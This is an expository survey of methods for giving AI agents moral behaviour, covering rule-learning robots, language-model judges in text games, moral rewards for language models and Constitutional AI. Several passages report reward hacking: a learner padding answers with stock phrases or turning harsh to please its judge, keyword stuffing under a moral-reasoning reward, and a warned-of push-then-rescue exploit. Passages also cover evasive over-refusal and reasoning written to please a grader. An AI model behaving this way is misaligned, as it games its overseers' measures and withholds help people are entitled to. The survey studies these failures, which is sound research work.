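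A correction can also teach more than the judge intended. The algorithm ranks the rule in the feedback above every rule that the learner was following at the time, even if the rules didn't conflict. If someone had been on the bridge during the first correction, well out of the robot's way, the learner would have immediately ranked rescue above not pushing, though the judge might only have meant to point out the drowning person.

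### Three networks trained with rewards

The rescue rule doesn't specify how to reach the drowning person, so Dargasz trained three neural networks. The first learned to deliver the package, and the second learned to rescue people and takes control whenever the robot is obligated to rescue someone. The third estimates which action would push someone off the bridge, so that the system can block it.

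The rules thus determine which obligation the robot follows, but rewards still shape how it follows that obligation, so reward hacking remains possible. Dargasz rewarded the rescue network only when nobody was left in the water, because a reward for each rescue might have taught it to push people in and pull them out again.

The judge in the experiments was a program that ranked rescue first and gave feedback for 100 episodes. Dargasz had trained the networks before this feedback began, so the designer already knew which obligations the robot would need. Dargasz acknowledges that this conflicts with the aim of learning new reasons from feedback. A more complete system would have to add and train networks as new obligations came up.

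The judge's criteria also differed from what the networks had learned. The judge objected whenever the robot stepped onto an occupied bridge, while the network blocked only steps that would push someone. Its criteria called for rescuing whoever had fallen in first, while the robot went to the nearest person. These objections had no effect because the learner already had the right rules. People acting as judges could find this frustrating. Dargasz suggests also using the judge's feedback to learn the rewards.

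### Forty-four people pushed off the bridge

Dargasz compared this robot with one trained by the weighted-sum method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. The second robot received the delivery reward plus 3.45 times a moral reward, which was 1 for a rescue and −1 for pushing someone. The weight of 3.45 is slightly below the 3.56 needed to cover every state, so the method's guarantee may not strictly apply. Both robots worked on a 7 × 7 grid with one bridge. One person crossed the bridge while another walked along the southern shore, always fell in at the same spot, and drowned after 15 steps if nobody came.

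| Result in 1,000 test runs | Reason-based robot | Reward-trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Successful rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

Neither robot let anyone drown, so the reward-trained robot's higher number of rescues doesn't show that it was better at rescuing people. It had learned where the person would fall in, and waited there. The other robot often delivered its package before anyone needed help.

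The difference in pushes is more important. The reason-based robot detected a conflict in 44 runs and pushed someone in each. It also rescued the people it pushed, but it didn't need to push them. The reward-trained robot waited a step for the bridge to clear and still arrived in time.

Dargasz argues that it was reasonable to teach the robot to hurry because the judge didn't know how long a person could stay afloat. The reward-trained robot relied on timing that might not hold outside the simulation, which is a fair warning about deploying it elsewhere. But a human judge who watched the robot taught to hurry push 44 people into the water unnecessarily would have good reason to reconsider the ranking.

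Dargasz also tested the reason-based robot with random drowning times. Every run began with the conflict at the bridge, and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person into the water.

| Chance of drowning at each step | Successful rescues in 1,000 runs | People pushed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

The robot always put the rescue first, so at the higher risk it pushed more people than it rescued. Dargasz did not test the reward-trained robot here because the method for calculating its weight assumed that each action's outcome was certain. A rough calculation suggests that rewards of 1 for a rescue and −1 for pushing someone would favour waiting in both cases, if one step is enough for the bridge to clear. Waiting would then lower the chance of a rescue by at most 10 percentage points in one case and 30 in the other, while going ahead has a 50% chance of pushing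 someone.

The strongest argument for numerical rewards is that a learner can weigh probabilities and delayed consequences without anyone having to write a rule about them. Baum and colleagues also grant that moral rewards are appealing because they fit directly into ordinary reinforcement learning, without a separate reasoning module. But the designer has to assign numbers to rescues and pushes, and those numbers indirectly determine how the conflict is resolved.

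Dargasz sees an advantage in ignoring the probabilities. A reward-trained robot might suddenly change its behaviour when the risk of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, a difference that hardly matters morally. Dargasz calls an agent morally robust if morally significant changes in its behaviour are proportional to those in its circumstances. By that definition, however, behaving the same way when the risk triples is also a weakness.

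The thesis proposes two remedies, neither of which Dargasz tested. The first is a rule that puts not pushing first if the robot can probably wait and still complete the rescue, and puts the rescue first otherwise. The second splits the rescue obligation in two. Rescuing people before they drown would rank highest, followed by not pushing anyone, and then by rescuing people as quickly as possible. Under either remedy, the robot would wait when it had time, but it would need a good estimate of how much time it had.

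### The right rules in a changed environment

Dargasz then had people fall into the water from a bridge instead of the shore. The reason-based robot made only 99 rescues in 396 runs with someone in the water, because it kept heading for the old spot. The reward-trained robot did worse, with 61 rescues in 791 such runs.

The reason-based robot was easier to repair. Dargasz retrained its rescue network for 7,000 episodes and left the rules and the other two networks unchanged. The reward-trained robot needed a newly calculated weight and another 30,000 episodes of training. Both robots then rescued people reliably.

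In another test, a person stood permanently on one of two bridges, and Dargasz moved them to the other. The reason-based robot pushed the person off in 438 of 1,000 runs without detecting any conflict, because its network didn't recognise the danger in the new place. The robot kept its priorities in new situations but not its ability to act on them. Checking its rules would not have revealed either failure.

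On a 9 × 9 map with three bridges and four people, the reason-based robot made 568 rescues in 577 runs with someone in the water. It pushed 40 people, again only when its obligations conflicted. Dargasz had no reward-trained robot to compare it with because the weight calculation exceeded a two-hour limit. The problem lies in the exact calculation rather than in rewards in general, since the approximate search by Mayoral-Macau and colleagues handled a far larger game, though without the guarantee.

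### People in the judge's role

Baum and colleagues expect people to make good judges because people are used to telling others what they should have done and why. A bystander could say that the robot should have rescued someone who was drowning, and the system would record the obligation and the reason. Giving such feedback seems easier than choosing a reward, but neither work tested it with people.

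Judges can only teach the learner reasons that the system can represent. Suppose a bystander objects that the person in the water was a child. If the designers' list of facts doesn't include age, the learner can't store this reason. The designers therefore limit what the judges can teach, even if the judges decide every verdict.

Dargasz suggests that a group of stakeholders, including ethicists, could act as the judge and decide by voting or public deliberation. The robot might also start with some reasons that many ethical theories support. Dargasz warns against relying on public opinion alone, since this could amount to assuming that whatever most people approve of is right.

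People may also contradict each other, or themselves. Baum and colleagues leave this problem to future research and propose a program as the first judge because its feedback can be kept consistent. With their algorithm, contradictory feedback could leave the robot with no guidance in the situation where judges disagree. Suppose one judge teaches it to put rescue first, and another later corrects it for pushing someone. The algorithm adds the new ranking without removing the old one, so each rule outranks and defeats the other, and neither binds the robot.

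Even one consistent judge could cause this. A judge might think that not pushing should come first, but happen to correct the learner about a drowning person while someone is on the bridge. The learner would then accidentally rank rescue first. If the judge later tried to correct the ranking, the new correction would contradict the first.

The system could let each new correction replace older ones, but then whoever corrected it last would decide. A group could agree on its feedback before sending it, though this would take time. Averaging numerical scores would avoid the logical contradiction but would hide the disagreement from the learner, as in the electricity grid.

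### When reward-trained conduct counts as moral

The reward-trained robot behaved better in the original bridge test, but it had no rule about rescuing people or not pushing them. Knoks and Slavkovik offer a way to decide whether such behaviour counts as moral. They require a moral reward function distinct from the task reward. Behaviour is moral if it belongs to a policy that scores highest on this moral function.

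Knoks and Slavkovik apply the test to a Pac-Man agent by Noothigattu and colleagues that learned from demonstrations to avoid eating ghosts. The rewards inferred from these demonstrations mix success at the game with the intended moral penalties. They conclude that there is no separate standard for calling the agent's behaviour moral, even when it leaves the ghosts alone.

They don't discuss the bridge robots, but the reward-trained one seems to pass. Dargasz defined the rewards for rescuing and pushing separately before adding them to the delivery reward, so we can assess the robot's policy by the moral part alone. The robot rescued everyone who fell in and pushed nobody. The weight was meant to make the best overall policy a moral one, so this behavior was not just a lucky side effect of pursuing the delivery.

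Passing the test doesn't show that the standard is good. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss "Cake or Death", a toy problem by Abel and colleagues in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. In one state, killing three people earns the highest "ethical" reward, so it counts as the moral choice there. People still have to defend what a moral reward function rewards, just as they have to defend a judge's rules.

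### The same rescue for a different reason

Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish doing the right thing from responding to a situation in a fitting way. Someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, unlike someone who gives the same amount because most doctors have brown eyes. The charity benefits equally from both donations, just as a drowning person is equally well off whether the robot that rescues them is following a rule or maximising a reward.

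The reason may still matter for what the robot does next. If it acts because someone is in the water, we can expect it to attempt a rescue elsewhere too. The experiments only partly support this. When the dangerous spot moved, the reason-based robot kept its rule but usually went to the wrong place.

Reasons also help people understand and challenge a decision. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that an outweighed reason doesn't disappear. If you miss dinner with a friend to save a drowning child, you may still owe the friend an apology. The reason-based robot can show that it had a reason not to push someone and that the rescue rule overrode that reason. A single total reward doesn't record this. Separate moral rewards would preserve some of this information, but not which facts justified the action.

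It is reasonable to care about a robot's reasons even when two robots behave identically, particularly if someone has to answer for the harm. But the judge that Baum and colleagues define can't check them, because it receives only the situation and the action. It would give no feedback to either a robot that has learned to put rescue first or one that picked the rescue rule at random. Dargasz's software can display a robot's rules and priorities, so a human judge could inspect them and correct the robot that picked at random before it chose differently.

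## Language models as a conscience for agents in text games

The judges described so far evaluate only what their designers have put into code, such as a purchase above 100 Wh or a person in the water. A language model can evaluate an action described in ordinary words, so designers don't have to list the relevant facts in advance. It can also learn what people consider wrong from examples they have labelled. Researchers tested such judges in text games, where the player reads about a scene and decides what to do next.

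### The Jiminy Cricket games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) adapts 25 text adventures by the 1980s games company Infocom. The work is unrelated to the Jiminy advisor. Players type commands and earn points for solving puzzles. Immoral actions often lose no points and sometimes earn them. On routes that human experts wrote for these games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

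Students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' code and labelling the morally relevant events. They gave each event a degree from 1 to 3, with murder at 3, theft at 2 and attempted theft at 1. An act counts as immoral if it is bad in some respect, even if something more important could justify it.

These labels are used only to measure the learner's behaviour, not to train the learner. A separate language model acts as the judge, so the measure of success doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts, unlike in the electricity grid.

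The learner uses one language model to propose commands and a neural network to estimate their Q-values. The judge is RoBERTa-large, a small language model by current standards, which the researchers trained on everyday situations labelled according to people's moral intuitions. It reads each command as a short sentence, such as "I steal the key", and scores how immoral it is. The learner then chooses by an adjusted Q-value:

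Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − λ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here c is the context, a is the command and f(a) is the judge's score. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set the penalty λ to 10, which effectively bans any command that scores above the threshold.

In an invented example, a guard is asleep beside a key and the threshold is 0.5:

| Command | Q-value | Judge's score | Adjusted Q-value | Adjusted without a threshold |
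|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the guard's key | 6 | 0.9 | −4 | −3 |
| Search the desk | 4.5 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The judge makes the learner search the desk instead of stealing the key. The last column shows every Q-value minus 10 times the judge's score. With this version, the small score the judge gives to searching the desk is enough to make the learner wait. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested this version, the learner made less progress and behaved worse than it did with a threshold.

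The judge isn't given the scene description, so it couldn't detect from the command "take key" that the key belonged to the guard.

The next table gives the main results. Immorality is the sum of the degrees of harmful acts toward others in an episode. Agents started from five different positions in each game, and progress is the share of the remaining points they earned.

| Agent | Immorality | Progress |
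|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Learner without a judge | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Learner with the language model as judge | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Learner with the students' labels as judge | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The language model judge reduced immorality by 39%. The paper's text also gives a figure of 64%, which doesn't match its tables. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, but just over half of the reduction came from two, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. The judge was right on only 63.4% of a set of hard moral questions. The result with the students' labels suggests that a more accurate judge could prevent nearly all the immoral acts.

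It is less clear that a conscience leaves game progress unaffected. The learner earned less than 4% of the points with or without the judge, so it rarely reached situations where progress might require doing wrong. The expert, who finished every game, had by far the highest immorality.

A single score also can't represent people who care about different things. *Patronus* (Sagar, 2026) replaces it with five scores, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Designers can prioritise these scores differently, and agents with different priorities showed distinct patterns of behaviour in the same games.

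### The MACHIAVELLI benchmark

In 2023, Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a larger set of 134 games in which the agent picks from a list of options. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) describes a scene where a hunter threatens the player with a rifle. The player can shoot him, grab the rifle or kick his legs away. One of the game's achievements is to eliminate the hunter, so an agent rewarded only for achievements has an incentive to shoot.

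The benchmark labels 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as killing, stealing and deception. It also measures how much power the agent gains and how often it reduces the well-being of other characters (disutility). According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), reinforcement learning agents without ethical guardrails achieved the most goals and had the highest rate of unethical behaviour.

The artificial conscience for these games scores each option for immorality, disutility and power-seeking. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, give its adjustment to the Q-value, which amounts to:

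Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ λₖ · 1[fₖ(s, a) > τₖ]

The sum runs over the three kinds of harm, each with its own penalty and threshold. Suppose shooting the hunter has a Q-value of 7 and grabbing the rifle has 5.5. Shooting exceeds the thresholds for immorality and disutility, with a penalty of 1 for each, so its adjusted value is 5. Grabbing the rifle exceeds no threshold and stays at 5.5, so the learner grabs the rifle. If shooting had a Q-value of 8, its adjusted value would be 6 and the learner would shoot. A high enough Q-value can outweigh a small penalty, whereas the penalty of 10 in the Jiminy Cricket games worked as a ban.

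Swoboda and Lauwaert compared Pan's results for learners with and without the conscience. The conscience improved behaviour in ten of the 13 categories but made it worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the judge's training data didn't clearly mark white lies as wrong, which may partly explain the result. The weakness may also depend on the games, because when Mujtaba and colleagues trained both kinds of learner on ten of them, the conscience reduced deception by about 31% and trespassing by about 48%.

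A language model can also play these games itself, and an instruction to behave morally can replace the judge. In Pan's results, GPT-4 with such an instruction did better in every category except deception, where it did slightly worse.

### Steering an agent after its training

Mujtaba and colleagues wanted to change an agent's behaviour without retraining it. They first trained an agent for each game to earn as many points as possible. They also trained classifiers, small language models that each detect one attribute of an action. The classifiers learned from other games in the benchmark, so they had to work on unfamiliar stories.

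The attributes were disutility, four kinds of power, and ten kinds of violation: deception, killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, intending harm, manipulation, unfairness, stealing, spying, and trespassing. In the main experiments, each agent was steered away from one attribute at a time.

When the agent has to choose, the system converts its Q-values into probabilities, with higher ones for better options. It does the same with the classifier's output, giving higher probabilities to options that are less likely to have the unwanted attribute. It then mixes the two:

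P(a) = (1 − m) · P_agent(a) + m · P_classifier(a)

The mixing weight m is between 0 and 1. If the agent would shoot the hunter with probability 0.8 and the classifier for killing gives that option 0.1, then m = 0.5 only lowers the probability of shooting to 0.45.

The table compares this method with the artificial conscience on ten games. Scores for violations and power-seeking are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100.

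| Agent | Points (% of those available) | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162.1 | 163.7 |
| Trained with the artificial conscience | 27.7 | 105.7 | 106.3 |
| Steered after training, m = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| Steered after training, m = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 |

Some loss of points is unavoidable, since a few achievements require immoral acts, such as being cruel to a child. The conscience removed most of the excess violations and kept 93% of the points. Steering with m = 0.5 removed slightly more violations but lost almost half of the points. With m = 1, the agent's training no longer affected its actions, and it scored about the same as an agent that chose actions at random.

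Steering has a clearer advantage when designers want to prevent one kind of act. With m = 1, the agent steered away from killing scored 50 for killing, compared with 102 for the agent trained with the conscience. For deception, the figures were 65 and 98. But the games' alternative to a serious wrong is often a milder one, so an agent that kills less may deceive more.

Mujtaba and colleagues also steered agents toward violations, and the results make their main findings look weaker. With m = 0.2, the points-trained agent scored 106.0 for total violations when steered away from them and 107.8 when steered toward them, compared with 162.1 when unsteered. Its points fell to about 19 in both cases. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from disrupting the agent's plans, regardless of the steering direction. Stronger steering did give control over single attributes. With m = 0.8, the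 score for killing was 74 in one direction and 144 in the other.

False alarms probably lose the agent points too. The classifiers detected about 90% of the actions with the target attribute, but such actions are rare. The published figures for stealing imply that only about 6% of the actions flagged as stealing were actually stealing. Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because they make an agent more cautious.

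### Acting on choices or on learning

When a judge acts on an agent's choices after training, designers can switch to another attribute or adjust m immediately, and people with different values can use the same trained agent. The artificial conscience requires a new round of training for each game, which took 50,000 steps in these experiments.

An agent trained without the judge may rely on plans that the judge disrupts when it is added later, as happened with Neufeld's filter in Pac-Man. The Jiminy Cricket judge avoids this by adjusting the agent's choices during training, so the agent can learn what it can achieve by acceptable means.

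Steering can also undo earlier moral training. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the conscience-trained agents toward killing with m = 0.8, the agents' score for killing rose from 102 to 163, about the same as for agents trained only for points. They present this as a way to correct values that turn out to be wrong, but it would work equally well for removing good ones.

A judge that adjusts Q-values has to evaluate an action before its result is known. A judge that adjusts rewards can evaluate it afterward, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge is an advantage. They tried using the same language model to subtract 0.5 from the reward for each immoral act. Immorality fell to 2.15, compared with 1.90 when the model adjusted Q-values. When the students' labels replaced the model as judge, immorality was 1.26 with adjusted rewards and 0.13 with adjusted Q-values. But the penalty on Q-values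 was 10, much larger than the penalty on rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from adjusting Q-values instead of rewards.

### Rewards for duty and for total welfare

The agent can itself be a language model that learns from moral rewards. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

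The model read the table of points and its opponent's previous move, with the actions named only "action1" and "action2". It received one of these rewards:

| Type of reward | Reward after each move |
|---|---|
| Selfish | The model's own points |
| Duty | −3 for defecting if the opponent cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Total welfare | Both players' points added together |
| Selfish and duty combined | The model's own points, minus 3 for breaking the duty |

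An answer that named neither action cost 6 points.

Defecting earns the model 1 point more than cooperating in the same round, whatever the opponent does. The penalty of 3 outweighs this gain. Cooperating raises the total by 2 points, from 4 to 6 or from 2 to 4.

The models mostly learned what their rewards encouraged. Against an opponent that copied the model's previous move, the selfish model learned to defect, and the welfare model learned to cooperate. The duty model almost never defected against a cooperator. Tennant and colleagues also trained models on selfish rewards for 500 episodes and then on moral ones for another 500. In tests, these models played much like those trained only on moral rewards.

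The researchers then tested the models on four other two-player games, with new names for the actions. The duty model almost never broke its norm. The welfare model cooperated nearly every time, even in a game where maximising total welfare required defecting. Cooperation had always produced the higher total during training, so the rewards did not distinguish "maximise welfare" from "always cooperate".

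In *Pedagogical Games*, training a language model on games that contained only numbers reduced its harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated environments. The training worked with repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, but not with two-player games about returning favours. The games' difficulty also had to suit the model's ability.

### Rewards for moral reasoning

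In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) rewarded a language model for its reasoning as well as its decisions. Using two-option moral dilemmas, they trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B, another small open model, each to follow one of three frameworks: utilitarianism (which aims at the best outcomes), deontology (which concerns duties) or virtue ethics (which concerns character).

Claude Sonnet 4 had previously reasoned through every dilemma under each framework and picked an option. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. The label is to kill the soldier under utilitarianism and not to under the other two frameworks. Many utilitarians would dispute the utilitarian label, but the trained model gets its reward for matching it.

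The reward for each answer is:

R = R_decision + min(0.3 × number of keywords, 2)

R_decision is 3 if the model picks the labelled option, −1 if it picks the other and −3 if its decision is unclear. The keywords come from a list of terms associated with the framework. An answer with the labelled option and three keywords gets 3 + 0.9 = 3.9. An answer with the wrong option and seven keywords gets −1 + 2 = 1. An and Du capped the bonus so that keywords can't make up for a wrong decision.

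However, the formula only detects keywords and doesn't check whether the argument supports the decision. The training algorithm compares four answers to the same dilemma. If all four clearly choose the same option, their rewards differ only because of the keywords, so the model learns to use more of them.

After training on 119 dilemmas, An and Du tested the models on 50 new ones without mentioning any framework:

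| Framework | Alignment score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | Below 0.586 |

The changes are large for two of the frameworks, but training for virtue ethics lowered the score. An and Du suggest that further training was ineffective because the model already preferred this framework. The formula converts the model's agreement with the three frameworks into relative scores that add up to 1, so a score of 0.964 doesn't mean that the model made the utilitarian choice 96.4% of the time. The researchers also used the test dilemmas to pick the best result, which may make the method look better than it is. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then declined. The new dilemmas came from the same collection as the old ones, so the test shows that the models can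 handle similar cases, but not whether they can handle moral problems in general.

The scores measure only decisions, so they don't show whether the reasoning improved. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a reason not to assume it did. A model rewarded for its own moral arguments shifted from exploring questions to giving direct verdicts, though it didn't commit to one school of ethics. When asked to argue as a Kantian, it used 18.9 Kantian terms per 1,000 words, down from 21.9 earlier in training.

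### Separate judges and fixed formulas

| System | What evaluates the action | What the evaluation changes | Separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiminy Cricket | A language model trained on moral examples | Choices, during and after training | Yes |
| MACHIAVELLI's artificial conscience | A language model that scores three kinds of harm | Choices during training | Yes |
| Steering after training | A classifier for each attribute | Choices after training | Yes |
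| Tennant and colleagues | A formula based on moves or points | Rewards | No |
| MoralReason | A formula with stored labels and keywords | Rewards | No |

In MoralReason, Claude acted as a judge by labeling a collection of dilemmas once, before training. It can't respond to what the learner writes, and its labels cover only those dilemmas.

A fixed formula takes little compute, and anyone who understands it can see exactly what it rewards. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* proposes combining such formulas with learned reward models, and lists simplicity and a lack of flexibility among the formulas' weaknesses. A formula can penalise defection in the prisoner's dilemma because the program records every move, but a story has no comparable record of when a character is lying.

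A learned judge can evaluate such a scene, but people can't correct it by editing a rule. They have to find or write new examples, retrain it and check that its other verdicts haven't become worse. Language models that grade answers against written principles make part of this easier, because people can revise the principles directly.

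## Language models that grade other models against written principles

AI developers train chatbots with judges that apply principles written in ordinary English. The learner and the judge are separate language models, and the learner's action is its answer to a user.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this approach from the AI company Anthropic. The usual method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare tens of thousands of pairs of answers and the learner gets rewards for the kind of answer they prefer. Bai and colleagues kept the human comparisons for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they replaced the people with a judge model and a list of 16 principles, which they called a constitution.

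### From a principle to a reward

The method starts with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, so it also helps with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the chatbot recommends an app. When prompted to criticise and rewrite its answer, the chatbot advises against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy. The researchers repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each of 182,831 prompts, then trained a new model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

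The judge comes in at the next stage:

1. The new model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. The judge receives the conversation, both answers and one principle, which the system draws at random from the list. One principle favours the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
3. The judge returns a probability that each answer is the better one.
4. A third language model, the preference model, learns from these probabilities to give any single answer a score.
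5. The learner practises answering prompts and receives the preference model's score as its reward.

The preference model learns from pairs but has to score answers one at a time. The logistic function connects the two by converting the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A is better than B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.22), or about 0.82. Suppose the judge had given A a probability of only 0.6. Training would then move the two scores closer together, toward the difference that fits 0.6:

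| Judge's probability for A | Score difference that fits it |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 1 | No finite difference |

The last row probably explains a problem Bai and colleagues had when they also tried a judge that reasoned step by step before choosing an answer. The reasoning usually ended by naming one answer, so the judge's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and learners trained on them gave more extreme answers. The researchers got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6.

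The preference model doesn't receive the principle that the judge applied. Suppose 12 of the 16 principles clearly favour A and four clearly favour B. The preference model would learn a probability of about 0.75 for A, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.1. As with the averaged scores in the electricity grid, the learner can't tell from this difference that the principles conflict.

The scores are also only relative, since adding 10 to all of them would leave every probability unchanged. A preference model can therefore rank two bad answers, but no score marks the point below which an answer is unacceptable.

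### Comparisons with human feedback

Bai and colleagues first tested whether language models could judge answers accurately. They used 438 pairs of answers, about half of them deliberately difficult, in which researchers had marked the better answer. The largest models, especially when reasoning step by step, were nearly as accurate as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. Because Anthropic's researchers wrote and ranked the pairs, the test measures agreement with those researchers rather than with people in general.

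In the main test, crowdworkers talked to two models at once and picked the better answer at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. Among similarly helpful models, they found those trained with the judge less harmful than those trained on human feedback. The judge-trained models also almost never gave evasive answers such as "I can't answer that".

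But the instructions for the comparison favoured the new method. The researchers told the crowdworkers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection over an evasive one. The people whose feedback had trained the older models had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasiveness. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this change in instructions probably lowered the older models' scores. The new method may therefore have scored higher partly because the judge's principles were closer to the test's instructions.

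A separate measure, which avoids this problem, used a language model trained on people's ratings to score answers to 64 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 4. The judge-trained models became less harmful during training, but so did the model trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Together, the results are good evidence that a judge can replace human labels for harmlessness, and weaker evidence that it works better than them.

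With too much training, the learner found ways to score well that the designers didn't want. It became overly harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers. The behaviour seemed to improve, but they judged this by reading answers and didn't measure it. The electricity grid experiments didn't test this kind of correction.

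Written principles are also easier to debate than a mass of human choices, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues. This is hard to dispute for the principles themselves, since anyone can read 16 short instructions and tens of thousands of labels are impossible to summarise. However, the learner's reward comes from a neural network trained on 318,127 comparisons, of which people made 135,296. Reading the principles doesn't show what that network rewards. The stock phrases, for example, were not requested in any principle.

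### A judge that reads the policy

In Constitutional AI, the learner can learn the preferred behaviour from its rewards without learning the principles themselves. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method that teaches the learner the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering.

To produce the first training examples, a model receives a prompt and the relevant policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge that also has the policy filters out poor examples. The learner trains on the rest with the policy removed from the prompt, so it has to recall the policy without seeing it. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a judge that has the policy grades the learner's answers, and each grade serves as the reward.

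| | Constitutional AI | Deliberative Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge receives | The conversation, two answers and one principle | The prompt, one answer and the relevant policy |
| What it returns | A probability that each answer is better | A grade |
| Where the reward comes from | A preference model trained on the judge's choices | The judge |

During reinforcement learning, the judge doesn't see the learner's reasoning. If it graded the reasoning too, the learner might start writing reasoning that pleases the judge while something else determined its answer. Hiding the reasoning from the judge makes that reasoning more useful to people who want to monitor the learner. However, the judge then can't tell whether an answer follows from the policy or is right by luck. The judge in the bridge rescue had the same limitation.

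Guan and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 models, which they had trained this way, with GPT-4o and other models. The o1 models were better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. Improvement on both is encouraging because a model can easily get better at one by getting worse at the other. But o1, unlike GPT-4o, was also trained more generally to reason at length, so this comparison doesn't show how much the judge contributed. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that such techniques help a model behave as intended in new situations but are "not a complete solution".

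### Principles from the public

Bai and colleagues described their choice of 16 principles as ad hoc and recommended that a larger set of stakeholders develop later versions. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI* with a sample of 1,002 US adults that was representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

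The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 remained. They counted a statement as irrelevant if it described behavior that changing the AI's principles couldn't produce, such as reporting illegal activity.

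Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares. A statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.38, even if most participants agree with it. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 90% and 80% support (0.72) would narrowly fail. The researchers chose this cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution had at the time.

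*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is partly unfair because the multiplication gives each group something close to a veto. But this veto protects only the groups that the software finds. A minority scattered across both groups, such as people with a particular disability, could object unanimously without lowering the score much.

The researchers merged similar statements and turned each result into an instruction for the judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two sets of principles shared about half of their ideas. The public's principles emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

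| Measure | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher |

The public's model probably resembled political groups less because it declined to give an opinion more often, but it was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Human raters found little difference between the two models in helpfulness or harmlessness.

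Because only the principles differed, the experiment is good evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. It doesn't show that the model does what the public asked, because Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether it followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that this question was still open. Both models also trained on the same prompts, which aimed to provoke harmful answers, so a principle about accessibility may rarely have determined which answer was preferred.

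The participants voted on each statement separately, so they never said which statement should take priority when two conflict. Huang and colleagues left these trade-offs to the model, but they think people should have much more say in them.

### What developers publish and what they train on

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long documents about how they intend their models to behave. A principle in these documents affects a learner only if the developer uses it in training.

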